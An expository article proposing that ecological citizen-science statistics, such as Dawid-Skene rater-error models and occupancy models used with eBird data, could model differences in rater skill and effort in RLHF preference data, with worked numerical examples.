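# Modeling rater skill and effort in human feedback with citizen science statistics

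## Uneven raters and uneven volunteers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgments of their output. These people, called raters, read two or more of a model's responses to the same prompt and record which they think is better. Developers use those records to steer the model toward the kind of response that raters choose. Raters differ in what they know, how closely they read and what they like, but the standard training method ignores who made each choice.

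Ecologists face a similar difficulty. Many records of where birds, butterflies and plants live come from volunteers, both experts and beginners, who choose when and where to go. Since the early 2000s, statisticians have built models that try to separate patterns in the wildlife from the habits of the people who record it. Some of these models might also help with the ratings used to train AI, but this is a proposal, and the relevant evidence comes from separate research on ecology and on raters.

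### From comparisons to a reward model

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

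The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. In it, a person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source.

Nobody can observe the quality of a response directly, so developers infer it from a large number of such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

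P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change these chances, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

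To fit the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r, and train the whole model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by maximizing the average of log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but doesn't identify the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula therefore assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as treating each label as a random draw from the whole population, whoever gave it. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, fits the same formula to the same three fields. Some researchers have added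 a reliability parameter for each rater to the basic method.

Under the formula, each record also has a pull on the scores equal to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the recorded choice. If A leads B by 2, another vote for A has a pull of 0.12 and a vote for B has a pull of 0.88. A careless vote for B therefore moves the scores about seven times as far as a careful vote for A.

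Pooling careful ratings with random ones shrinks the fitted gap between two answers. For example, when careful raters choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, the gap is 2. If half the ratings come from people who click at random, A wins 69% of the time and the fitted gap falls to 0.8. When guessing is equally common on all prompts, A still comes out ahead and the damage is modest. But if guessing is more common on long or technical prompts, the gaps shrink most on those prompts, and the language model is rewarded less for better answers to them.

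Now suppose that nobody guesses, but half the raters choose A 88% of the time and the other half choose B 88% of the time. A wins half the votes and the fitted gap is zero, just as it would be if every rater guessed. The two crowds look identical in the three-field record, but an analyst who knew which rater gave each rating, and had several from each rater on similar pairs, could tell them apart.

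### Five reasons why two ratings differ

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides rater disagreement into noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Anyone choosing a statistical correction needs finer categories: skill, effort, scale use, sincere differences of opinion, and chance.

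Skill is the ability to notice what is there. A rater who does not follow South African politics may well prefer the short, confident answer "Jacob Zuma", and rereading the answer would not help. Skill also varies by subject, so a rater can be reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others.

Effort is the time and attention a rater gives to one rating. An expert who skims can miss an error that a beginner would catch by reading to the end. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models effort as one of two hidden states, in which the rater is either fully committed or labels at random. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers attentiveness from each user's history of choices. If one of two models is stronger, attentive users should favor it more often, while casual users may pick either one equally often.

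Scale use is the way a rater turns an impression into a mark. In many interfaces, raters mark how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale without one. Two raters who both think B is clearly better might mark 6 and 8 on the longer scale because one of them avoids the ends. Early RLHF work with the 8-point scale reduced the marks to a choice of A or B before training the reward model. This removes most of the difference in scale use, but it also discards any information about the strength of the preference. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) note in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* that people who collect feedback often prefer finer scales because they carry more information. Differences in scale use remain a problem wherever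 developers keep those finer marks.

Raters can sincerely disagree even when both are able and careful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 100 cases of divergent preferences from each of two datasets. In some cases, the prompt had two valid readings and each response followed a different one. In others, raters disagreed about format or about whether the model should have refused the request. Errors in the responses also contributed, because raters can miss an error or disagree about how much it matters. Better training might reduce disagreements over errors, but it would not resolve differences in taste.

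The remaining variation is chance. The same rater, judging the same pair with the same care, might choose differently tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this because it gives a probability even when there is only one rater. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because only the systematic part has a structure that a model can learn. It also traces some disagreement to ambiguous texts and badly framed tasks. Conflicting ratings can therefore reflect the item (the response or pair of responses being rated) as much as the raters.

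A single rating does not show which of these causes produced it. Records of how people read can narrow the possibilities, but imperfectly. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements as they read pairs of responses. Re-reading was associated with agreement between raters, and long, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a response, the most obvious sign of low effort, was not associated with more disagreement.

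### What a bird checklist records

Volunteer bird recording has had a standard way to log effort for years. The largest source of these records is eBird, a project of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology in the United States. It passed two billion bird observations in June 2025 and gained 140,000 first-time users that year, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026).

An eBird volunteer, or observer, submits one checklist for each outing, such as a walk through a park or fifteen minutes beside a garden feeder. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality*, list seven things that eBird stores about each observation: who the observer was, the location, the time spent searching, the distance traveled, the number of birds of each species, the size of the party, and whether the list is complete. The same researchers found large differences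 in how many species each observer recorded in an hour among 3,660 observers along the coast of New England and the Mid-Atlantic states.

The time and distance matter because longer searches find more. *eBird Data*, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's guide for analysts, uses the example of the Wood Thrush, which breeds in the deciduous forests of the eastern United States. Longer checklists were more likely to include the bird, at least up to about four hours, and early-morning checklists were the most likely to include it. A report of no thrush after ten minutes at noon is therefore only weak evidence that none were there.

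Before submitting, the observer must also say whether the list is "a complete checklist of the birds you were able to identify". Answering yes means that the observer was out looking for birds and listed every bird they identified. They need not have found every bird present, which eBird's *What does 'birding was your primary purpose' mean?* describes as pretty much impossible. An observer who happens to see a Golden Eagle fly over football practice records it as "incidental" instead.

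This answer determines how an analyst can interpret a species missing from a checklist. In eBird's current guide for analysts, the example data for the state of Georgia contain 1,120,132 checklists and 41,432 records of Wood Thrush. If a complete checklist doesn't include the thrush, the analyst can record a zero. The analyst can't do this with an incomplete checklist, because the observer may have seen a thrush and not listed it. The guide calls the zero a non-detection, since the bird may have been present but undetected. Occupancy models allow for this by estimating presence and detection separately.

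Without the flag, a list reflects the observer's interests as well as which birds were present. Johnston, Matechou and Dennis (2022), in *Outstanding challenges and future directions for biodiversity monitoring using citizen science data*, compared complete and incomplete eBird lists from New York state and found that rarer species were overrepresented in the incomplete ones. Sightings reported without any list are the hardest to analyze, because nobody can tell where people looked and found nothing. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's response yields similar data. It records which users pressed it, but that record alone doesn't show who read the response carefully and pressed nothing.

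### How far the two settings match

| Bird recording | Rating AI responses | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Item: one response, or a pair of responses to the same prompt | Good. A text also stays the same between ratings, while birds move |
| Visit | One rating | Good, where several ratings of an item exist |
| Observer | Rater | Good, if the dataset keeps the rater's identity |
| Presence of a species | Latent state: the unobserved fact behind the rating, such as whether a response contains an error | Good for errors, doubtful for preferences |
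| Search time | Rating time | Partial. A slow rating may mean care, a hard item or an interruption |
| Distance traveled | Share of the response that the rater read | Partial, and it requires tracking of reading |
| Complete-checklist flag | A rater's statement that they checked the whole response for a given set of faults | No counterpart in the standard three-field record |

A species' presence is the part of the survey model that fits human feedback least well. Whether a thrush is in a wood doesn't depend on what anyone reports. Some ratings also concern facts of this kind, such as whether the president's name is right or a piece of code runs. But there may be no such fact about whether a warm answer is better than a brisk one, even for one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some ratings express no settled preference at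 all. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice 91% of the cases in which researchers had secretly swapped their choice.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to sort the cases by why a developer should heed the raters. Raters may be extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority to decide as representatives of the public. In the first two roles, a rater can be wrong about what the designers want or about the fact, so it makes sense to speak of a latent state and a rater's chance of detecting it. The fact may itself be a spread of opinion, such as how many people in a community find a joke offensive, and then a minority rater's view is part of what the developer wants to measure. In the third role, a dissenting rater has not missed anything,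 so a statistical model that treated the rater as a poor detector would wrongly discount their vote.

Pairwise choices also differ from checklists in how oversights appear in the data. An observer who misses a thrush leaves a blank, but a rater who misses the false claim in response A still has to choose, and may choose A, which counts as a vote for the worse response. To fit such data, a model that allows only for missed birds would also need to allow for false positives, meaning reports of something that is not there. Judgments of single responses are closer to a checklist, particularly when the question is whether the response contains an error and the rater confirms having read all of it.

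Nobody appears to have fitted an ecological model to preference data. In early December 2026, six searches of the preprint server arXiv, two of the open web and one of the medical index PubMed turned up no such study. The searches paired terms from ecology (occupancy, eBird, observer skill, capture-recapture) with terms from AI training and testing (RLHF, preference data, annotators, reward models, evaluation of language models). They did not cover a citation index, so they could have missed a paper with unusual vocabulary.

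Several papers are related to this approach. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) conversely applies models of annotator error to ecology, using labels for 117 bird species. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* adapts an occupancy model to account for false positives from AI software that identifies species. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses capture-recapture, a way of estimating animal numbers from repeated catches, to score generated text, but does not model raters.

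*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) is the closest in form to the citizen science models. It uses a language model's repeated yes-or-no judgments of the same items to estimate how common the positive state is, how often the model accepts a negative item, and how often it rejects a positive one. If the positive state is a species being present and the repeated judgments are visits, this is close to an occupancy model with false positives. The method has to assume that the model accepts positive items more often than negative ones, because otherwise swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" would not change the fit. The judge is a language model and the task is classification, so the method has yet to be tested on human raters or on preferences.

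## How Dawid-Skene models estimate rater error

Human feedback usually comes without an answer key, so an analyst can't measure a rater's error rate by counting mistakes and has to estimate it from the ratings alone. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often each clinician makes a mistake in a patient's record when nobody knows the patient's true condition.

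*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original Dawid-Skene data. Anaesthetists judged the health of 45 patients before surgery from a standard form, using a four-point scale. One of them judged every form three times, several weeks apart. Analysts could count each anaesthetist's mistakes if they knew each patient's true condition, and they could work out each patient's most probable condition if they knew how often each anaesthetist made each kind of mistake. They know neither at the start, so the Dawid-Skene model estimates both together.

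### Class frequencies, confusion matrices and EM

For each true class k, the model has a number π_k, the share of items that belong to that class. The classes might be "contains a factual error" and "contains no factual error". For each rater j, it has a confusion matrix, which lists the probability θ_j(l | k) that the rater gives label l to an item of true class k. A rater who catches 80% of errors but also flags 10% of sound responses has this matrix:

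| True class | Rater's label: "error" | Rater's label: "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Contains no error | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row of a rater's confusion matrix adds up to 1, so a rater has two free numbers with two classes and twelve with four. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count 63 free numbers in the anaesthetists' study, 12 for each of the five raters and 3 for the class frequencies. The study had only 45 patients from which to estimate them.

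To find the probability of all the labels on one item, suppose for a moment that its true class is k. Multiply π_k by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave. Then add up the results over all the classes, because nobody knows which one is true. Multiplying across items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset:

L = Π_i Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_j(y_ij | k)

Here y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, Π means a product and Σ means a sum. Each item's product includes only the raters who labeled it. Multiplying the raters' probabilities requires conditional independence, meaning that among items of the same true class, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely.

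Dawid and Skene maximized this likelihood with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". It alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the class frequencies and confusion matrices fixed and computes q_i(k), the probability that item i belongs to class k:

q_i(k) = π_k Π_j θ_j(y_ij | k) / Σ_m π_m Π_j θ_j(y_ij | m)

The M-step holds those probabilities fixed and updates the frequencies and matrices, with N as the number of items:

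π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(l | k) = [sum of q_i(k) over the items that rater j labeled l] / [sum of q_i(k) over all the items that rater j labeled]

The M-step calculates each rater's error rates as ordinary proportions, except that an item can count partly toward each class. If an item has a 0.8 chance of containing an error and a rater labeled it sound, the M-step adds 0.8 of a missed error and 0.2 of a correct pass to that rater's tally. The analyst repeats the E-step and M-step until the estimates stop changing.

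EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. The starting values therefore matter, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. A simple choice is to start with the majority vote on each item.

Walter and Irwig fitted the two-class model to readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists recorded whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lining of the lungs, and they disagreed about 145 of the men. Measured against the majority reading, the first radiologist missed 11 of 76 cases, or 14.5%, but the model estimated that radiologist's miss rate at 23.5%. Comparing raters with the majority makes them look more accurate than they are, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

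The second radiologist had the highest estimated miss rate (35.6%, against 25.1% for the third) and the highest false-alarm rate (3.5%, against about 1% for each of the others). With these estimates, the E-step formula gives a 27% chance of thickening when only the first radiologist reported it, but 6% when only the second did. A majority vote would classify the man as healthy in either case.

The miss rates are uncertain even with 1,692 men. The first radiologist's miss rate of 23.5% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition, by the model's estimate. Ratings of AI responses would have the same problem if errors were rare, since even a large set of ratings could include few errors for a rater to catch or miss.

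### The weight of a vote

With two classes, the E-step amounts to a weighted vote. Take the simplest case, in which rater j gives the right label with probability p_j whichever class is true. A vote for class 1 multiplies the odds in favor of class 1 by p_j / (1 − p_j). A vote for class 2 divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds of class 1 = ln(π_1 / π_2) + Σ_j v_j ln(p_j / (1 − p_j))

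Here v_j is +1 for a vote for class 1 and −1 for a vote for class 2. The weight of a vote is therefore the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose a rater with accuracy 0.9 prefers the first of two responses, and two raters with accuracy 0.6 prefer the second. The first rater's weight is ln 9, or 2.20. The other two raters each have a weight of ln 1.5, for a total of 0.81. If both responses were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the log odds in favor of the first are 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1. The first response is therefore better with probability 0.80, even though the majority chose the second.

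A rater with accuracy 0.5 has a weight of zero, so raters who click at random do no harm once the analyst has identified them. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time. Weights grow without limit as accuracy approaches 1. Estimating a rater's accuracy as 0.99 when it is really 0.9 roughly doubles the weight of their vote.

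When a rater's accuracy depends on the true class, the weight depends on which label they gave. For the rater in the matrix above, a report of an error has a weight of ln(0.80/0.10) = 2.08 and a report of no error has a weight of ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50. The report of an error is stronger evidence because this rater raises false alarms less often (10%) than they miss errors (20%).

### Why it usually takes three raters

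A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. Whether rater accuracy is identifiable depends mostly on how many raters label the same items.

With two equally common classes and one accuracy per rater, the labels from two raters aren't enough to determine how accurate each one is. Let p be a rater's accuracy and let c = 2p − 1, which is their chance of being right minus their chance of being wrong. If two raters make independent mistakes, their agreement rate minus their disagreement rate equals c_1 c_2. Suppose they agree on 58% of items and disagree on 42%, so the product is 0.16. Both raters could have accuracy 0.7, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or one could have accuracy 0.9 and the other 0.6, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. More ratings from the same two people would give a more precise estimate of the product, but wouldn't show which pair of accuracies is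 correct.

A third rater supplies two more products, and the three can be solved for each rater:

c_1² = (c_1 c_2)(c_1 c_3) / (c_2 c_3)

If all three pairs of raters agree 58% of the time, then c_1² = 0.16 and the first rater's accuracy is 0.7. None of the three raters can be exactly at chance, because the formula would then divide by zero when estimating the other two.

Walter and Irwig reach the same minimum of three raters for the full two-class model by counting. With R raters, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns, made up of two error rates per rater and the frequency of one class. The raters can produce 2^R patterns of labels on an item, and since the shares of those patterns add up to 1, the data provide 2^R − 1 independent numbers. Two raters are too few because they provide only three numbers for five unknowns, whereas three raters provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Adding classes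 does not change the minimum, but it increases the number of ratings needed for stable estimates.

Two raters can be enough if the analyst already knows one rater's error rates, perhaps from a test with an answer key. They can also be enough if both label two groups of items in which the classes have different frequencies. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided that each rater's error rates are the same in both groups. For AI feedback, the groups could be responses from a strong model and a weak one, but raters might well find the strong model's errors harder to spot, which would violate that assumption.

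Not every item needs three ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the general model is identifiable when trios of raters have labeled enough items in common and their confusion matrices are informative. But if each item has only one rating, there is no agreement between raters to measure, so the basic model can't estimate their error.

Even with three raters, the equation above gives only c_1², so c_1 could be +0.4 or −0.4. Three raters who are right 70% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as three who are wrong 70% of the time. In general, swapping the names of the classes and changing the confusion matrices to match leaves the likelihood unchanged. Analysts resolve this label-swapping ambiguity with an assumption from outside the data, usually that raters are right more often than wrong, or that one particular rater is.

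The assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but it can fail when a well-written false answer fools most readers. If such answers were common, the model would treat the shared mistake as the truth and estimate low accuracy for the raters who noticed the problem. It would also estimate low accuracy for raters who sincerely hold a minority view on a matter of taste.

### When raters share mistakes

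Suppose three raters each have accuracy 0.7, and one prefers the first response while the other two prefer the second. Their votes have equal weight, so one vote on each side cancels out and the remaining vote gives the second response a probability of 0.70. Now suppose one of the two raters who agree copied the other's answer. There are then only two independent votes, which cancel out, so the probability should be 0.50.

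That calculation takes the accuracies as known. Estimating them from the same ratings makes the problem worse, because extra agreement raises the estimates. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, and one always copies another. The copying pair agree on every item, and each agrees with the independent rater 58% of the time. The three-rater formula then gives the copying pair an accuracy of 1.00 and the independent rater 0.58.

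Occasional copying also badly distorts the estimates. If one rater copies another on half the items, the formula gives each of the pair an accuracy of 0.88 and the independent rater 0.61. When the pair outvote the independent rater, the fitted model puts the probability that they are right at 0.97, but the true probability is 0.57.

Raters can make the same mistakes without copying each other, since they may have had the same training or find the same items hard. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and every rater is right 95% of the time on the easy items and 55% of the time on the hard ones. Average accuracy is 0.75, but the three-rater formula gives 0.82 because raters agree often on the easy items. When all three give the same label, the fitted model assigns a probability of 0.99 that they are right, while the true probability across easy and hard items together is 0.92.

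Walter and Irwig warn that positively correlated mistakes make error rates look too low and can make an independent rater look less skilled than the rest. The results of their X-ray study could mean that the second radiologist was less accurate or that the other two tended to make the same mistakes. Three raters are too few to tell which, because the model estimates seven parameters from seven independent counts and fits them either way. A fourth rater leaves six degrees of freedom for a test of fit, but the test may have little power, and a poor fit can have causes other than correlated mistakes.

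*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* measured the problem in an extreme setting, with language models as the raters. Seven models judged 250 items ten times each, under three different prompts. On a set of items with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments from one model contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The conversion uses the correlation ρ between two ratings of the same item:

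effective number of ratings = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten ratings carry as much information as 1.8 independent ratings, and even an unlimited number would carry only as much as 2. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, a model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers excluded the value computed from human labels.

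Ten answers from one language model should share far more mistakes than answers from ten people would, so these figures do not apply to human raters. They do show that a Dawid-Skene model can be wrong with high confidence. Human raters who follow the same guidelines or consult the same chatbot before answering could cause a milder version of this error.

### What the main extensions add

The basic model gives a rater the same error rates on every item. GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", lets those rates vary with item difficulty. For two classes, the chance that rater j labels item i correctly is sigmoid(α_j β_i), where α_j is the rater's ability and β_i is positive and larger for easier items. The log-odds of a correct label are α_j β_i, so GLAD weights each rater's vote by the rater's ability times the item's ease. A rater who is right 90% of the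 time when β is 1 is right only 63% of the time when β is 0.25.

This accounts for shared mistakes that come from difficulty, but it adds a parameter for every item, and three ratings give little information about an item's difficulty. GLAD also assumes that a good rater's accuracy approaches chance as items get harder. It therefore can't represent an item that misleads good raters, such as a plausible false claim on which most of them do worse than chance.

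MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) models carelessness. It assumes that on each item, a rater either gives the true label, with probability t_j, or ignores the item and picks a label out of personal habit, such as usually clicking the first option. With five labels, MACE needs 5 free parameters per rater, while a full confusion matrix needs 20. MACE needs fewer because it leaves out honest confusion between particular classes.

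With only two labels, MACE has the same number of parameters as the full matrix and can match any rater who does better than chance. The ratings alone then cannot distinguish carelessness from lack of skill. One rater might read 60% of pairs, judge all of those correctly and flip a coin on the rest. Another might read every pair closely and be right 80% of the time. Both are 80% accurate and produce the same pattern of ratings. Telling them apart requires information about effort, such as reading time, or about which items each got wrong.

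Priors improve the estimates for raters who have labeled only a few items. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, including some in the 1979 paper. A rater who appears to be right on three items out of three gets an accuracy of 1 and, by the log-odds formula, a vote of infinite weight. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software acts roughly like eight earlier ratings in each true class, 60% of them correct. With that prior, three correct ratings out of three give an estimate of (3 + 4.8) / (3 + 8) = 0.71. The prior has little effect on a rater with 270 correct out of 300, whose estimate moves from 0.90 to 0.89.

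A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data instead. It assumes that raters' error rates vary around a group average, and it fits the average and the spread along with its other parameters. The model pulls each rater's estimated error rates toward the average, strongly if the rater has few ratings and only slightly if they have many. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Pullin and colleagues report that earlier simulations and examples generally favored the hierarchical version over the original model.

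The basic model gives every item the same prior class probabilities π_k. Another group of methods replaces these with the output of a classifier that takes the item's features as input, and trains the classifier and the confusion matrices together. Labels on one item can then help estimate the classes of similar items, which is useful when each item has few labels. For preference data, the classifier could be a reward model.

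Ibrahim and colleagues compare several such methods on images labeled by people. On the ImageNet-15N dataset, CrowdLayer, which gives each rater one fixed confusion matrix, reached 61.36% accuracy. COINNet, which allows for occasional items where a rater's usual error rates do not hold, reached 93.71%. Another method that assumes fixed error rates reached 81.13%, so that assumption explains only part of the gap between CrowdLayer and COINNet.

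One approach to correlated errors sorts raters into groups by how their labels correlate. Each group has a hidden opinion, which may be right or wrong, and its members report that opinion with individual errors. Ten people who share a misconception then count as roughly one source. In a simulation by Ibrahim and colleagues with 80 raters in four groups, methods that estimated the groups first were more accurate than those that ignored them.

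*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* instead adds a single correlation parameter. With this parameter, the 95% intervals for the share of right answers and the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value 90% of the time on the balanced items. The model then needs five ratings per item instead of three.

### Results against majority vote

Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates on three two-class tasks labeled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task has known answers, which the methods did not use.

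| Task | Items | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene with EM | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart two kinds of blue bird in photographs | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% | 8.33% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% | 7.12% |
| Judging whether a document is relevant to a search | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% | 29.23% |

The 1979 method beat majority vote on all three tasks. On the bird photographs, it cut wrong labels from 23 to 13. The relative gain was smallest on the search task, where nearly a third of the labels were still wrong. On the two text tasks, newer ways of fitting the model improved only slightly on EM.

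On the search task, three alternative methods did much worse, with error rates between 43% and 52%, well above that of majority vote. All three used simpler models of rater error, with at most one accuracy for each rater.

Gains are also uneven when raters label words in a text. In another comparison in the same review, the Dawid-Skene model and majority vote both scored 0.22 out of 1 when raters marked parts of speech. On biomedical text, the model scored 0.66, compared with 0.60 for majority vote.

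All of these tasks have right answers, so the results say little about judgments of style or helpfulness.

### Stored images and sounds in citizen science

Citizen science projects already use models from the Dawid-Skene family when volunteers label stored evidence, such as photographs or recordings. Like an AI model's response, this evidence stays the same however many people examine it, so disagreement must come from the volunteers or from the difficulty of the item. But two people who visit a wood on different mornings may disagree and both be right. Ecologists usually analyze such visits with occupancy models. One of these, the Royle-Link model, allows for false positives in much the same way as a two-class Dawid-Skene model.

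One large example comes from Gravity Spy, a project that helps physicists search for gravitational waves. The LIGO observatory's detectors pick up many bursts of noise, called glitches, and volunteers sort images of them into types. *Scalable Variational Gaussian Processes for Crowdsourcing* (Morales-Álvarez, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) models 1,828,981 labels that 3,443 volunteers gave to 173,565 images, or more than ten per image. The model has a confusion matrix for each volunteer across 15 classes and also uses 256 measured features of each image. On a test set of 9,997 images that astrophysicists had labeled, it outperformed methods built on deep learning.

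The full matrix matters here because some types of glitch look alike, and volunteers confuse particular pairs. In a separate simulation with 60,000 handwritten digits, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues created five artificial raters. Three had accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%, one labeled at random, and one usually gave the digit after the true one. The model recovered all five confusion matrices closely and got only 20 digits wrong. The rater who was usually wrong helped because a consistent mistake is easy to reverse. The simulation was a favorable test, though, because every rater labeled every digit and their mistakes were independent by design.

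Bird recordings from Finland have far fewer labels per item. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* used 3,997 ten-second clips from a web portal on which 46 birdwatchers listed the species they heard. Each birdwatcher labeled about 129 clips on average, so each clip had roughly one and a half birdwatchers on average. About 97% of the possible labels were missing.

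The model gives each birdwatcher a rate of hearing species that are present and a rate of reporting species that are absent. In the fuller versions, both rates vary by species around the birdwatcher's overall level, so someone can be reliable on owls and poor on warblers. Other versions use the tendency of some species to sing in the same places. With so few labels, the results must depend heavily on prior information, such as the rarity of false reports. The approach was substantially more accurate than majority vote when checked against clips labeled by a highly reliable ornithologist.

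AI feedback often takes a similar form, with many items, few ratings of each, and raters who know some subjects better than others.

### Left and right in a preference pair

A confusion matrix can express much less about a rater when the data are preferences. A rater who compares two responses chooses between the labels "left is better" and "right is better", and developers often randomize the sides so that they have no connection with quality. When the labels are "contains an error" and "contains no error", they describe different kinds of item, and a rater can be good at recognizing one kind and poor at recognizing the other.

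Suppose a rater chooses left with probability a when the left response is better, and chooses right with probability b when the right response is better. These two numbers fill the whole two-class confusion matrix. They can be rewritten as:

accuracy p = (a + b) / 2

position bias d = (a − b) / 2

Position bias is a tendency to choose one side regardless of the responses' content. Because the left response is better half the time, the rater chooses left in a fraction 1/2 + d of pairs. The analyst can measure the bias by counting left choices, without knowing which responses are better, and needs agreement with other raters only to estimate the rater's accuracy.

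A rater who chooses left on 60% of pairs and has an accuracy of 0.75 has d = 0.10, a = 0.85 and b = 0.65. This rater's vote for the left-hand response has a weight of ln(0.85/0.35) = 0.89, and a vote for the right-hand response has a weight of ln(0.65/0.15) = 1.47. The right-hand vote counts for more because it goes against the rater's habit. A single accuracy is enough to describe a rater with no position bias.

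An analyst can make the two labels more meaningful by basing them on a property of the responses, such as "the longer response is better" and "the shorter response is better". The confusion matrix would then show whether a rater favors longer responses, but not whether the rater is taking a careless shortcut or really prefers detail.

A yes-or-no class also doesn't record how much better one response is. A rater may be right nearly every time when one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense, but only about half the time when both are good. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a way to model both rater error and differences in quality. It gives each response a Bradley-Terry score and each rater a probability of reporting the preference correctly, and estimates both from the comparisons. Under this model, even reliable raters disagree on close pairs, so dissenting on a close pair lowers a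 rater's estimated reliability less than dissenting on a lopsided one.

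## How occupancy models separate absence from non-detection

Clinicians can miss a condition or report one that isn't there, and the Dawid-Skene model allows for both mistakes. Ecologists began by modeling only missed species. If a volunteer listens at a pond and hears no toads, either the pond has none or its toads did not call. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) introduced what became the standard model for this problem. It is called an occupancy model because it estimates the share of sites that a species occupies.

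### Why repeat visits matter

The MacKenzie model's two parameters are ψ (psi), the probability that the species is present at a site, and p, the detection probability, which is the chance that one visit finds the species if it is there. A single round of visits is enough to estimate only the product of the two. If observers hear toads at 12% of ponds, toads might live at 30% of ponds and be audible on 40% of visits to those ponds, or live at 12% of ponds and be audible on every visit.

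Repeat visits separate occupancy (ψ) from detection probability (p). Suppose two raters check the same 1,000 AI responses for factual errors, and neither ever flags a sound response. Each rater flags 120 responses, including 48 that both flag. Every response that rater A flagged contains an error, and rater B caught 48 of those 120, so B's detection probability is 0.4. B's 120 flags are therefore about 40% of all the flawed responses, so there are about 300, of which the two raters together flagged 192.

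This works only if the raters' misses are conditionally independent, as in the Dawid-Skene model, and if the response stays the same between the two ratings. MacKenzie and colleagues adapted the reasoning from capture-recapture methods.

With more visits, the model assigns a probability to each site's detection history, a string of ones and zeros. For five visits with the same detection probability, two examples are:

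P(01010) = ψ(1 − p)p(1 − p)p(1 − p)

P(00000) = ψ(1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

If any visit to a site detected the species, the species must be present there. If no visit did, the species may be absent, or it may be present but missed every time, so the model adds the probabilities of these two cases. The analyst multiplies the sites' probabilities together and finds the values of ψ and p that make the whole dataset most probable. If nobody visited a site on some occasion, the calculation omits the term for that occasion, so sites can have different numbers of visits.

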